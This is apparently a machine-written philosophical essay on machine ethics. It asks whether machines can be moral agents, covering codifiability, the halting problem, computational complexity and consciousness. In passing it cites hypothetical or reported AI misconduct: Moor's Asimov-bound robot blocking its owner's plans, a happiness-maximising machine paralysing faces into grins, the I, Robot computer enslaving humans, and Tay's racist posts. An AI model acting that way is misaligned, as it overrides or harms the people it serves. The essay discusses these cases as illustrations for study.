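# Does human ethics exceed what machines can do, or does building moral machines expose flaws in our theories of ethics?

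## What is the dispute about?

Machine ethics is the field that tries to give machines the ability to take moral considerations into account. Unlike the older field of computer ethics, which deals with what people do with computers, it deals with what machines themselves do. Most work in the field aims to build an artificial moral agent, a machine or program that weighs moral considerations in choosing how to act. The motive is largely practical. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) pointed out that engineers often cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation, so they cannot settle every choice for it beforehand. One of their examples was a bank's computer that blocked Allen's credit card at a petrol station near the end of a drive from Texas to California. For a more serious case, they asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused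 a relative a life-saving operation.

Attempts to build such agents keep running into difficulty, and philosophers disagree about what the difficulty means. A 2009 case from Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* illustrates the disagreement. The reader is hiding in a cellar with friends and neighbours while enemy soldiers search outside. The soldiers will kill everyone if they find them, and the baby in the reader's lap starts to cry and will not stop. Wallach asks what the reader would do, and what the reader would want a robot nurse to do if the baby were in its care. He does not state the grim option of smothering the baby to silence it.

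There is no agreed moral answer to program into a machine. Copying ordinary opinion would not produce one, because people do not simply count lives. Wallach notes that most people would divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but few would push a large man off a bridge into the train's path to save five.

One can take the lack of an answer as a fact about machines. A parent in that cellar would act out of love and terror and would have to live with the result, and perhaps no program could put a robot in that position. The "limit view" is that human morality requires capacities machines cannot have. But people have no settled answer for the parent either, and have never had to write one down, so the lack of an answer can also be taken as a fact about ethics. The "repair view" is that building moral machines reveals flaws in our theories of ethics, and that we can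 mend them.

### Four theories that do not run as written

Most attempts to program morality have started from one of four theories.

Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. An agent who applies it directly has to list the available acts, predict how each would affect everyone's well-being, and add up the effects.

Under Immanuel Kant's universal-law test, a person may act on a principle only if they can will that everyone act on it. A lying promise fails the test because if everyone made lying promises, nobody would believe a promise and the lie would not work.

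W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless another duty outweighs it. He gave no formula for weighing them and left that to judgement in each case.

Virtue ethics starts from character. On a common version, the right act is what an honest, brave and kind person would do in the circumstances. Such a person learns to notice what matters through upbringing and practice, much as people learn a craft.

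A programmer cannot directly implement any of these theories. Wallach observes that even the utilitarian sum, which sounds the most mechanical, would take extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology, and a tremendous amount of computing. Ross's theory assigns no weights to its duties, and virtue ethics offers a virtuous person as a model but no instructions. Allen and his co-authors object more generally that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible acts, sometimes recommend nothing, and in some cases require endless calculation because an act's consequences have no natural stopping point.

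Rules written specifically for robots fare no better. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor pointed out that robots obeying this law might have to leave their owners and roam the world preventing harm. A robot assistant might also block many of its owner's plans, because nearly every plan carries some risk. A human servant given the same order would not behave this way, because the servant would understand its purpose.

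### The two positions as arguments

Set out in steps, the limit view runs as follows.

1. Acting morally in the full human sense requires some particular capacity.
2. No machine can have that capacity.
3. So no machine can act morally in the full human sense, however good its program.

People who think human ethics exceeds what machines can do disagree about which capacity machines lack. Some say it is a kind of judgement that is not codifiable, meaning that nobody could state it in full as a finite set of principles that an agent can apply without further moral judgement. Others say it is consciousness, feeling, or having a life of one's own to answer for. These are separate arguments, so one can fail even if another succeeds.

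The repair view takes more steps.

1. A good theory of ethics should be able to guide an agent who knows the theory and the relevant facts.
2. When programmers write out an existing theory for a machine, it yields contradictory instructions, or no instruction, or a calculation that nobody could finish.
3. A person who followed the theory to the letter would meet the same trouble.
4. So the trouble lies in the theory, and since the programmer can see where it broke down, someone can revise it and try again.

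Allen and colleagues put this as a question: if we cannot implement a theory as a program, how can it give people sufficient guidance? The question has force, but much depends on what "sufficient" means. A defender of the limit view can reply that nobody ever meant an ethical theory to be sufficient, because philosophers wrote for readers who already had a moral sense. A theory might help such readers and still be useless to an agent that had nothing else. If this is right, the first premise of the repair argument is false.

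The second premise of the limit argument is open to a similar objection. Someone who holds the repair view will ask what the missing capacity does when a person uses it. If the defender can describe that, engineers can try to build it, and if not, it is hard to see how anyone could know that machines lack it. Moor makes a similar argument about algorithms. He grants for the sake of argument that no algorithm gives the right answer in every situation, but says that people still act ethically by some procedure, and asks why we could not give a robot an equivalent one. This is a fair challenge, though it assumes that what people do is a procedure, which is part of what the limit view denies.

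Both views start from the fact that a given ethical theory will not run as a program as written, so another failed program is not by itself evidence for either. They disagree about what people draw on to make moral decisions where the theory falls short. On the limit view, it is something in the person that no theory could contain, while on the repair view, it is moral knowledge that people have but have not yet stated.

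Both views could be right about different parts of ethics. In the cellar case, our theories may well lack an adequate account of how to weigh one life against many, and further work could narrow that gap. But a better account of duties would not settle whether anything a robot did there could be a sacrifice or leave it with guilt. Allen and colleagues expected a similar split. They thought some moral decisions might be quite easy to implement, while skill at others was far beyond what anyone then knew how to simulate.

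Other explanations support neither side. A robot nurse might fail only because it cannot tell how near the soldiers are, which is an engineering problem. Or the cellar case might be a true dilemma, in which every option is wrong, and then the lack of an answer would not be a defect in the machine or the theory. Both sides tend to pass over these possibilities a little quickly.

### What kind of agent is at issue

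Some of the dispute comes from people using "moral agent" in different senses, some much more demanding than others. Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent.

- **Ethical impact agents** are machines whose actions have moral consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. His examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
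- **Implicit ethical agents** have moral considerations in their design, usually to do with safety or security. A cockpit alarm that warns the pilot of the ground is one, and so is a cash machine that pays out the right amount.
- **Explicit ethical agents** identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- **Full ethical agents** do all this and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

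Moor recommends the explicit agent as the target. It is demanding enough to interest philosophers and does not require features that machines might never have.

Wallach and Allen use a scale with two dimensions: how much autonomy a machine has, and how sensitive it is to moral considerations. Allen explained the stages on this scale in a 2010 interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*. A machine has operational morality when its designers have made the moral decisions for it, which works in closed settings where they can foresee what will come up. In more open settings, the machine has to detect the morally relevant features itself and choose accordingly, which Allen and Wallach call functional morality. Such a machine monitors and adjusts its behaviour in light of harms and duties, but the term implies nothing about inner experience. Above functional morality is full moral agency,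 the kind people usually attribute to adult humans. Allen did not intend sharp boundaries between the stages, and he considered it an open question whether there is any limit to what machines can do.

Defenders of the limit view deny that machines can be full moral agents, while engineers want only functional morality. Whether these positions conflict depends on which capacity machines are said to lack. If it is consciousness, the positions are compatible, because a machine without consciousness might still behave impeccably. But if machines cannot have uncodifiable judgement, and good behaviour depends on it, functional morality will also break down somewhere outside the situations the designers had in mind.

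Moor answers the worry about consciousness by comparing ethics to chess. A chess program has no awareness, but it plays well because it receives adequate information and processes it properly. The analogy is weaker than it looks because everyone agrees on what winning at chess is, whereas Allen and colleagues stress that moral behaviour has no clear task specification. Moor partly addresses this problem elsewhere in the same article. Since people disagree about ethics, he would test a robot mainly by the justifications it offers for its decisions, and only secondarily by whether its decisions match ours.

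### Top-down and bottom-up design

There are two basic ways to build an artificial moral agent. In top-down design, programmers write software that applies a stated ethical theory or set of rules. In bottom-up design, the system acquires moral judgement from examples, experience or simulated evolution, without anyone writing the principles in.

Allen sees openness as the main strength of top-down design, because people can read the moral commitments in the rules and use the rules to explain a decision afterwards. However, rules specific enough to apply in all circumstances are hard to write. "Never borrow a tool without asking" is a sound rule until someone needs the tool in an emergency. Bottom-up systems can respond to new situations on limited information, but once they become complex, it is often unclear why they produced a particular result. Allen and Wallach therefore favour a hybrid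 that reacts immediately from training and later checks the outcomes against principles. Allen conceded that this is a very hard problem and perhaps the point where the project becomes science fiction. In a doctoral thesis on moral machines, Stenseke favours the bottom-up approach, provided that builders attend closely to the human practices in which a machine will work.

The choice of design affects what an experiment can show. A top-down program's failure may be evidence against the theory it implements, but when a bottom-up system goes wrong, it is much harder to say which moral idea, if any, has failed, because the fault may lie only in its training.

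### How the dispute took shape

Doubts about computers and judgement are older than machine ethics. Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that human skill rests on a practical grasp of situations that nobody can spell out as rules. His argument extends easily to morality, though that was not his main subject. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to perform some tasks, whether or not they could, because those tasks call for human judgement and wisdom. People often cite the two together, though Weizenbaum's point is about what computers should do, not what they can do.

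Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) used simulations in which programs played games against one another. Whether a machine could run the classical theories became a prominent question in 2000, with a paper by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. Allen recalls that a leading figure in artificial intelligence had listed problems on which philosophers might help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen was a philosopher of mind and science, so he brought in Varner, an ethicist, and they began by asking whether a machine could compute the theories of Kant or Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. The three also considered a moral version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. An interrogator would read paired descriptions of what a human and a machine had actually done, with identifying details removed, and the machine would fail if the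 interrogator could identify it more often than chance. They saw that this might set too low a standard, since people often behave badly.

By 2005 the field had its own symposium, which included papers on a learning system for prima facie duties and a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions. Anderson and Anderson (2007) suggested in *Machine Ethics* that such work might lead to breakthroughs in ethical theory. This is the most optimistic form of the repair view.

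Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) offers some support to both sides. In its closing chapter, *Epilogue—(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics*, they held that trying to build a moral agent shows how rich human moral decision-making is and also informs our understanding of ethics. In an article that year, Wallach allowed that human morality may depend on something essential that no machine can simulate, but he also complained that philosophers' heavy stress on reasoning had left a fragmented picture of how people decide. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objected that the book did not sufficiently justify its focus on human morality as the model. If the reviewer is right, a machine's failure to match people is weaker evidence than either side supposes, because it isn't clear that matching people should be the goal.

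Language models, programs that learn patterns of words from large bodies of text, came next. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built an early one, Delphi, specifically for moral questions, according to Brown Political Review's *Artificial Ethics*. They rejected top-down design. Colin Allen said in the Carnegie Council podcast *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines with Colin Allen* that Delphi classed mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, and genocide to save a certain number of people as acceptable. General-purpose models have since become far more capable. They answer moral questions although nobody has programmed an ethical theory into them, though developers train many of them to follow written guidelines.

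A machine can now answer moral questions without a theory that can be run as a program, which makes both views harder to defend. A defender of the limit view has to argue that good answers are not enough, or that machines will fail to give them in some cases. The problem for the repair view is that a model that answers well without applying any particular theory has not tested one.

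## Can moral knowledge be written as rules or computed at all?

Philosophers have discussed judgement for longer than any other capacity that machines might lack. Aristotle thought that general statements about how to act hold only for the most part, and that a good person has to see what each situation requires. John McDowell took up this idea in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), which later writers often cite for the claim that ethics cannot be codified. Other philosophers later turned his claim into an argument about computers, which were not McDowell's subject.

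McDowell considers a reliably kind person, who notices when another's feelings matter and acts accordingly without consulting a rule. He thinks that if this person wrote down everything they know about kindness, however subtle the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. This could happen without any change of mind, because the code had never contained all of what they thought.

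Particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles, make a similar point with simpler cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a person who kills an aggressor to save their own life. This looks like an exception to the principle against killing, but a defender of principles can answer that the real principle was "killing is wrong except in self-defence". That principle will need another clause if the aggressor is a confused child, or if the victim could easily have outrun the aggressor. The two sides disagree about whether the clauses ever end. More examples won't settle this, since each side can account for any example after the fact.

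In "Towards a Phenomenology of Ethical Expertise" (1991), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart compared acquiring moral skill to learning to drive or play chess. A learner driver changes gear at a stated speed, while an experienced driver changes gear without thinking. A child similarly starts with "never lie", picks up exceptions, and may become an adult who usually responds well without consulting any rules. The brothers also described an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own. The experiment tested only one player, but it suggests that an expert's skill doesn't depend on conscious calculation. Kaplan's brain may still have been calculating unconsciously.

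### The argument against machines

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used the claim about codifiability to argue against autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision. Their argument, with one unstated step filled in, is roughly as follows.

1. Human moral judgement is not codifiable as a finite list of rules.
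2. A machine can only apply a finite list of rules.
3. So no machine can replicate human moral judgement.
4. It is morally problematic to deploy autonomous weapons with the aim of replicating human moral judgement if they cannot do it.
5. So it is morally problematic to deploy autonomous weapons with that aim.

Purves and colleagues also suggest what judgement might involve beyond rules. It might be the ability to adjust principles and verdicts about cases until they fit together, or to perceive a fact as a moral consideration. It might also be moral imagination, or moral experience with a particular felt character. They hold that robots cannot have these abilities even in principle. (They have a separate argument, that a machine could not act for the right reasons even if its decisions matched ours, which does not depend on codifiability.)

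It is plausible that ethics can't be codified, at least in the sense that nobody has produced a code that works. The argument is weaker when it concludes that machines therefore can't have moral knowledge. When McDowell was writing, a typical program was a set of explicit instructions about its subject matter, so it would have been natural to assume that a moral machine would need explicit moral instructions.

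### Why a rule needs interpreting

People would still have to judge how to apply even a complete moral code. McDowell borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, 1004, and insists that he is continuing in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule with another rule, but the pupil could misread that too.

Badea and Artus (2021) apply this to machines in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*. Their "Interpretation Problem" is that any rule or goal can be interpreted in unlimited ways, including some that fit the wording but that we would reject. In one of their examples, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a machine given the task of making people happy works out that happy people smile, and paralyses everyone's face into a grin. They find the same problem in Plato. If justice means telling the truth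 and paying one's debts, then a man who has borrowed a friend's knife should return it even when the friend is in a frenzy and wants to kill someone with it.

Badea and Artus's most useful example comes from American football. Players invented the flying wedge, in which the team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. It was within the rules and very effective, but the authorities banned it because it was dangerous and made the game dull. The rules didn't mention skill or artistry, and people judged the tactic by values outside them. Badea and Artus think moral rules always depend on outside values in this way. Adding a rule such as "always play artistically" wouldn't help, because players would have to interpret that as well.

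The need to interpret rules is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to make a machine safe by writing more of them, but it doesn't show that machines cannot be moral. If it stopped machines from following moral rules, it should also stop them from doing arithmetic, because Wittgenstein's example was about adding two, which pocket calculators do. A calculator doesn't interpret "add two". Its circuits produce an output, and we call the output correct because it agrees with how we apply the rule. A moral machine could in principle agree with us in the same way. The relevant difference is that people agree almost perfectly about sums and can check them, while they often disagree about how to extend a moral rule to a new case.

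Badea and Artus treat the problem as a risk that can be reduced rather than as proof of impossibility. They recommend teaching machines by example instead of by instruction, and limiting what machines can affect. A chess program that misinterprets its goal does no harm because it has no effect outside the game. They expect the danger to grow in proportion to a machine's causal connection with the world.

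### Arvan's trilemma

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that programmers have three ways to give a machine the meaning of moral terms such as "harm" or "autonomy", and that each goes wrong.

Arvan thinks any strict definition of moral terms will make a machine behave in ways that most people reject, because our own moral concepts are not strict. Kant, for example, held that we must never treat people merely as means. A programmer might turn this into a ban on physically damaging anyone who is not damaging someone else, but a robot surgeon following that rule could not make an incision. Arvan's own example is from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues a detective from a car crash and leaves a child to die because the detective's chance of survival is slightly higher.

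Alternatively, programmers can leave the machine some freedom to interpret the terms. Ethicists disagree about how to interpret nearly every principle, so it is unclear what would guide the machine. It might also interpret a principle in a way that justifies something terrible. In the same film, the central computer decides that a law against letting humans come to harm requires it to enslave people for their own good.

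The remaining option is for the machine to learn the meanings from human behaviour. Arvan objects that people steal and murder, so the machine would learn to do the same, and a more capable machine might be better at it.

The objection to learning seems the weakest of the three. People commit theft and murder, but they also condemn them, and a machine can learn from what people say as well as from what they do. Language models learn from text that describes crimes and text that condemns them, and they can usually tell a description of a crime from an endorsement of one. A machine might still learn common prejudices, which people do not reliably condemn.

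Arvan himself thinks machines could get past the trilemma. He argues that people do so by imagining different pasts and futures and by negotiating with one another about how to interpret a principle, and he expects that a machine with more processing power could do this more reliably. That puts him closer to the repair view, since he thinks psychologists can describe the missing capacity and engineers can copy it.

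In *Ethical Machines?*, Tubert is less hopeful about learning. She argues that we must either codify ethics, which we are nowhere near doing, or let machines learn it as children do. Children learn partly by making ethical mistakes, which we tolerate because we value their freedom to choose, but we don't tolerate such mistakes from machines. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay when it began posting racist messages, while people who posted racist comments stayed online.

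The chess program AlphaZero, which Tubert discusses, learned by playing against itself, where its losses did no harm and each game had a result it could learn from. A machine could also make its moral mistakes in a simulation, but its designers would have to decide what counts as a mistake. To do that for every case, they would need something like the code that Tubert says we lack. They could instead have people judge the simulated cases individually, but then how well the machine did would depend on whether human verdicts on some cases are enough to guide it in others.

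### Learning a skill that nobody can state

The main reply to the codifiability argument is that something can be computable without being codifiable. People can't say how they recognise faces, and no one has written a usable set of principles for doing it, yet computers have learned to do it from examples. A face-recognition program is still a finite set of instructions, but these are instructions for multiplying and adding numbers rather than principles about facial features. Likewise, a program could produce moral verdicts without containing any moral principle that a person could read off and apply.

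Chess also proved an awkward example for the Dreyfus brothers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mostly through rapid search. AlphaZero later learned to play at an even higher level in a few hours, with moves that its makers found alien. Neither program contained a complete set of principles that captured what a strong player knows.

Marcello Guarini tried the idea on moral cases in a 2006 article, "Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases". He used a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that takes its input one piece at a time and keeps a trace of earlier input. Each case was a schematic description of who acted, whether they killed someone or allowed someone to die, and the motive or the result, such as Jack killing Jill in self-defence. Guarini labelled a set of training cases as morally acceptable or unacceptable,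 and training adjusted the connections in the network until its outputs matched his labels. He did not program in any moral principle. The trained network gave plausible classifications for most of the cases that were not in its training set.

The experiment was tiny. Guarini chose the vocabulary and the labels, so the network never had to detect that a situation involved a killing, or that self-defence was relevant. Noticing such things is often the hard part in real life, and it is what McDowell's kind person is good at. The experiment does show that a machine can go from verdicts on some cases to verdicts on others without anyone giving it principles.

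Guarini did not think this vindicated the particularists. He concluded that they may underestimate the role of some principles. People also revise their verdicts, sometimes by comparing cases that differ in a single feature. Someone who accepts letting one person die to save five, but not killing one person to save five, can ask whether the difference between killing and letting die justifies the different verdicts. Answering seems to require at least a partial principle about what counts for or against an act. Guarini's network could classify cases, but reflecting on those classifications is a different task.

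His later article *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* also questions whether neural networks help particularists as much as Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, suggested. It relies on the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one of limited length and complexity. That idea helps show what is wrong with the codifiability argument, because "a finite list of rules" can mean two things.

The claim that ethics is not codifiable can be read in two ways. It can mean that no list of rules that a person could survey, learn and apply captures ethics. This may well be true, but machines are not confined to such lists. A large neural network, for example, contains billions of numbers, too many for anyone to survey. The claim can also mean that no finite set of instructions captures ethics, however long and unreadable. Machines are confined to such instructions, so on this reading no computation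 could match human moral judgement. McDowell's observation that codes run into exceptions does not support this stronger claim, because his evidence is about codes that people write and read.

A defender of the limit view can reply in two ways. One is to say that learned judgement will fail in situations unlike the training cases. This is a reasonable worry, but it is an empirical one, and people also do badly in unfamiliar situations. The other is to say that judging requires experience or understanding, so producing the right verdict isn't enough. The argument then depends on machines lacking experience or understanding, and no longer on whether moral knowledge can be written as rules.

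### The halting problem

Some authors have looked for a limit that would apply to any program, including one that learns. They appeal to a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish and give an answer or run for ever. Turing's result implies that no program can do this correctly in every case.

The proof starts by assuming that such a program, H, exists. Someone could then write another program, D, which takes a program's text as input and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H answers that it would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers that it would run for ever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers, which makes H wrong about D and means that H cannot exist.

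A problem is undecidable if no program can solve it in every case, but it can still have many easy cases. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, yet a program that counts to ten and then quits obviously will.

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue, in six steps, that machines that learn their moral principles bottom-up cannot be moral agents.

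1. Any yes-or-no moral question has the form: does action *x* have moral property *P*?
2. People check a new moral judgement against commitments they already have. A machine that reasons as people do must therefore also check that *x* is consistent with its earlier commitments.
3. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision on new information, in all circumstances and in time.
4. To be certain that a machine meets this condition, we would need a "Moral Checking Machine" that can tell in advance whether the machine will reach a decision or go on calculating for ever.
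5. Because of the halting problem, there can be no such checker.
6. So nobody can guarantee that the machine will always decide, and it is not a moral agent.

He illustrates this with a military drone that has learned three commitments: to destroy military targets, aircraft first; to minimise collateral damage; and to respect international law. It has decided to strike an air base when its sensors detect a group of civilians beside the target, apparently there as human shields. It must now decide whether to abort. If its calculation never ends, it will carry out its last decision and bomb the base, without having chosen to do so in light of the civilians.

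The argument has several problems. Turing's result rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but the drone's makers only need one that works for their drone. They could also do without a checker by adding a timer that makes the drone abort if it has not reached a new decision within two seconds. In Passamonti's story, an unfinished calculation leads to a strike only because the designers made striking the default.

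Passamonti says his conclusion holds for any system that learns bottom-up, including neural networks, because nobody can inspect what such a system has learned. This confuses not knowing what a system will output, or why, with not knowing whether it will produce an output at all. A standard feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always gives an output after a known number of steps. A language model can spend longer on some answers than on others, but its operators can cap the length.

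A timer guarantees a decision, but not a good one. Passamonti could ask for a checker that certifies that the drone's decisions will be right. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine, for an arbitrary program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. But engineers don't have to certify arbitrary programs, and they can build ones simple enough to verify, as makers of some aircraft software do. For the drone, the harder task would be to state what a right decision is, and Turing's result has nothing to do with that.

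The comparison with people is also weak. Passamonti says that a human operator in the same position would always decide on something, even if only to continue. This seems too generous, because human operators sometimes freeze. And if moral agency requires a guarantee, people are not moral agents either, since there is no Moral Checking Machine for them.

To exempt people, one would have to show that human thought does something no computation can do. J. R. Lucas (1961) and Roger Penrose (1989) tried to do so using Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Most logicians reject their arguments, partly because Lucas and Penrose assume that people can know their own reasoning is consistent. Passamonti gives no argument for exempting people and concedes that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions.

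An earlier argument from the same theorem avoids some of these problems. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, constructed a variant of the runaway-train problem in which a robot has two choices. The situation is deterministic and one choice is clearly morally better, but the robot provably cannot work out which one by any algorithm. They admit that the situation is artificial.

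Such a case could arise if a computer program controlled the points ahead of the train. If the program ever stopped, the train would go left and hit five people unless the robot intervened. If the program ran for ever, the train would go right and hit nobody, and intervening would kill someone. No single method gives the right answer for every program that might control the points. For any particular program, though, either a very simple robot that always intervenes or an equally simple one that never does would get it right.

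The robot in this example can judge that five deaths are worse than none, so it doesn't lack moral judgement. But it cannot predict a fact about the world on which the right choice depends, and a person standing at the points could not reliably predict it either. Englert and colleagues draw conclusions about responsibility and liability for what autonomous systems do, which seems a better use of the result than arguing about who can be a moral agent.

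### How long moral calculation takes

A problem can be solvable in principle and still take too long to solve. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses complexity theory to examine moral theories. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. They usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube, and intractable if it grows faster, for example by doubling with each item added.

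Suppose an agent faces twenty decisions in a row, with ten options at each, and wants to find the course of action with the best consequences. There are 10^20 possible courses. A computer that checks a billion of them every second will need 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in about three years, but adding three more decisions would bring the total back to 3,000. Any finite agent, human or machine, will have the same problem if it has to check every course.

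Stenseke analyses a similar problem using an imaginary agent that can instantly learn the moral value of any outcome and only has to compare outcomes. If the agent will perform just one action, the work grows in proportion to the number of available actions, which is manageable. Combining actions is harder because the value of two acts together may not be the sum of their separate values. Order can matter too. Evacuating a building before demolishing it has a different outcome from evacuating it afterwards. Stenseke works out the numbers for four available actions, and the larger numbers below follow from his formulas.

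| Available actions | Possible plans, ignoring order | Possible plans, counting order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10^18 |

A real agent also has to predict the consequences of its actions. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which events make others more or less likely. Stenseke's example links a public holiday, rain and stressed train operators to the chance of a runaway train. Computing exact probabilities in an arbitrary Bayesian network is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all networks unless P = NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe is false. Approximating the probabilities to within a guaranteed margin is also NP-hard in general. If the agent can observe only part of its surroundings and cares about consequences however far in the future, finding the best policy is undecidable,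 meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

Act utilitarianism most clearly demands such a search, if we take it as an instruction to calculate the best available act. Any other theory that tells an agent to maximise good outcomes has the same problem. Rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules with the best overall consequences, moves the search to the point where someone chooses the rules. Ross's list of duties still requires part of the search, because one of the duties is to do good.

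Theories that mainly prohibit kinds of action require much less computation. Stenseke cites Lindner and colleagues (2020), who compared several principles for judging whether a plan is permissible. Checking a plan for forbidden acts takes time proportional to its length. Applying the utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete, which theorists believe makes it even harder than the standard intractable problems.

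Stenseke points out that the simplicity that makes rules attractive for machines is partly an illusion. He considers a version of the Golden Rule on which an act is permissible if it satisfies the preferences of everyone else in the world. With two possible acts, five preferences per person and eight billion people, checking this would take 80 billion operations, or 80 seconds at a billion operations a second. The machine would still have to know everyone's preferences and how each act would affect them. Similarly, a rule against harming others is easy to check only for an agent that can already recognise harm. In *How to build nice robots* (2025), Stenseke adds that human laws seem simple to follow because courts interpret them and police enforce them.

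Virtue ethics suggests learning from examples, but this approach also has limits. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that no learning method does well on every possible task. A learner has to start with assumptions about the kind of pattern it will find, and these may be wrong. Stenseke acknowledges that neural networks still do much better in practice than current theory can explain.

The same caution applies to the results about search. They concern exact answers in the worst case, which may not be typical. In the example of twenty decisions, if each choice had no effect on the value of the others, the agent could pick the best option at each step by looking at only 200 options in total. If the choices interacted, but only by moving the agent among a thousand possible situations, it could work backwards from the end and make about 200,000 comparisons, which takes a computer almost no time.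 It has to check all 10^20 courses only if there is no such pattern. Computers play chess better than people do, even though no computer can search all the possible games.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. But he also proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", which holds that similar computational limits constrain human moral thinking. No one has ever seen a person solve large intractable problems exactly. A parent who makes a good decision in a few seconds must be using shortcuts, and the complexity results give no reason to think that machines can't use shortcuts too. The results therefore give little support to the view that human ethics exceeds what machines can do.

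They fit the repair view better, since a person who strictly followed act utilitarianism would get stuck where the machine does. Whether this counts against the theory depends on whether utilitarians ever meant people to apply it this way. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard of right action, not as a strict procedure for making decisions.

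## Does moral judgement need consciousness or feeling?

Even if a machine learned to give good moral verdicts without a written code, and gave them quickly enough to be useful, a defender of the limit view could still deny that it makes moral judgements, on the grounds that it has no experience of anything. People confuse at least three versions of this objection, which concern what moral agency requires, what moral understanding requires, and what moves an agent to act. Evidence against one version may not count against the others.

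*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defines phenomenal consciousness as the subjective feel of an experience. A mental state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A creature that saw shapes and colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious without being sentient. A creature could also feel pain but never guilt, so sentience does not guarantee moral emotions.

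### Accountability, understanding and motivation

Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, starts from accountability. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Only something that others can properly hold to account for its behaviour is a moral agent.
2. Accountability requires the capacity to choose freely and knowledge of right and wrong.
3. Both of these presuppose consciousness.
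4. So only conscious beings can be moral agents.

Himma argues that to know right from wrong, an agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in plain cases, such as seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person. He admits that none of these requirements refers to consciousness, so his argument depends on the third step. He supports that step mainly by arguing that praise and punishment are rational only towards beings who can experience states such as pride and shame.

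Himma's argument gives too little support to the claim that moral judgement needs consciousness. It may be pointless to praise a machine that cannot enjoy praise, but as Semler says, the machine could still have done something praiseworthy. It also seems that a machine could have the abilities on Himma's list without conscious experience, and language models already apply the rule against murder to clear cases. Himma's argument is stronger on whether a machine can be morally responsible, which is a separate question from whether it can make moral judgements.

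In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that neither algorithms nor moral zombies can be moral agents, because they lack moral understanding. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically and behaviourally identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect vulnerable people without ever feeling empathy or remorse. Véliz thinks algorithms are partial, real-life versions of such creatures, because they take over some human decisions and feel nothing.

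1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons, so it must understand them.
2. Nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain or pleasure feels like.
3. Zombies and algorithms have felt neither.
4. So they cannot be moral agents.

In one of Véliz's examples, a person asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason if it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction without knowing what aching arms feel like.

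The second step is the doubtful one. Véliz requires only some sense of pain and pleasure, not experience of the particular pain in question, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler asks why even that is necessary. An agent that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain affects their behaviour, and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like, and Semler thinks it could still work out its obligations. People also recognise wrongs they cannot imagine from the victim's side. We don't know what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

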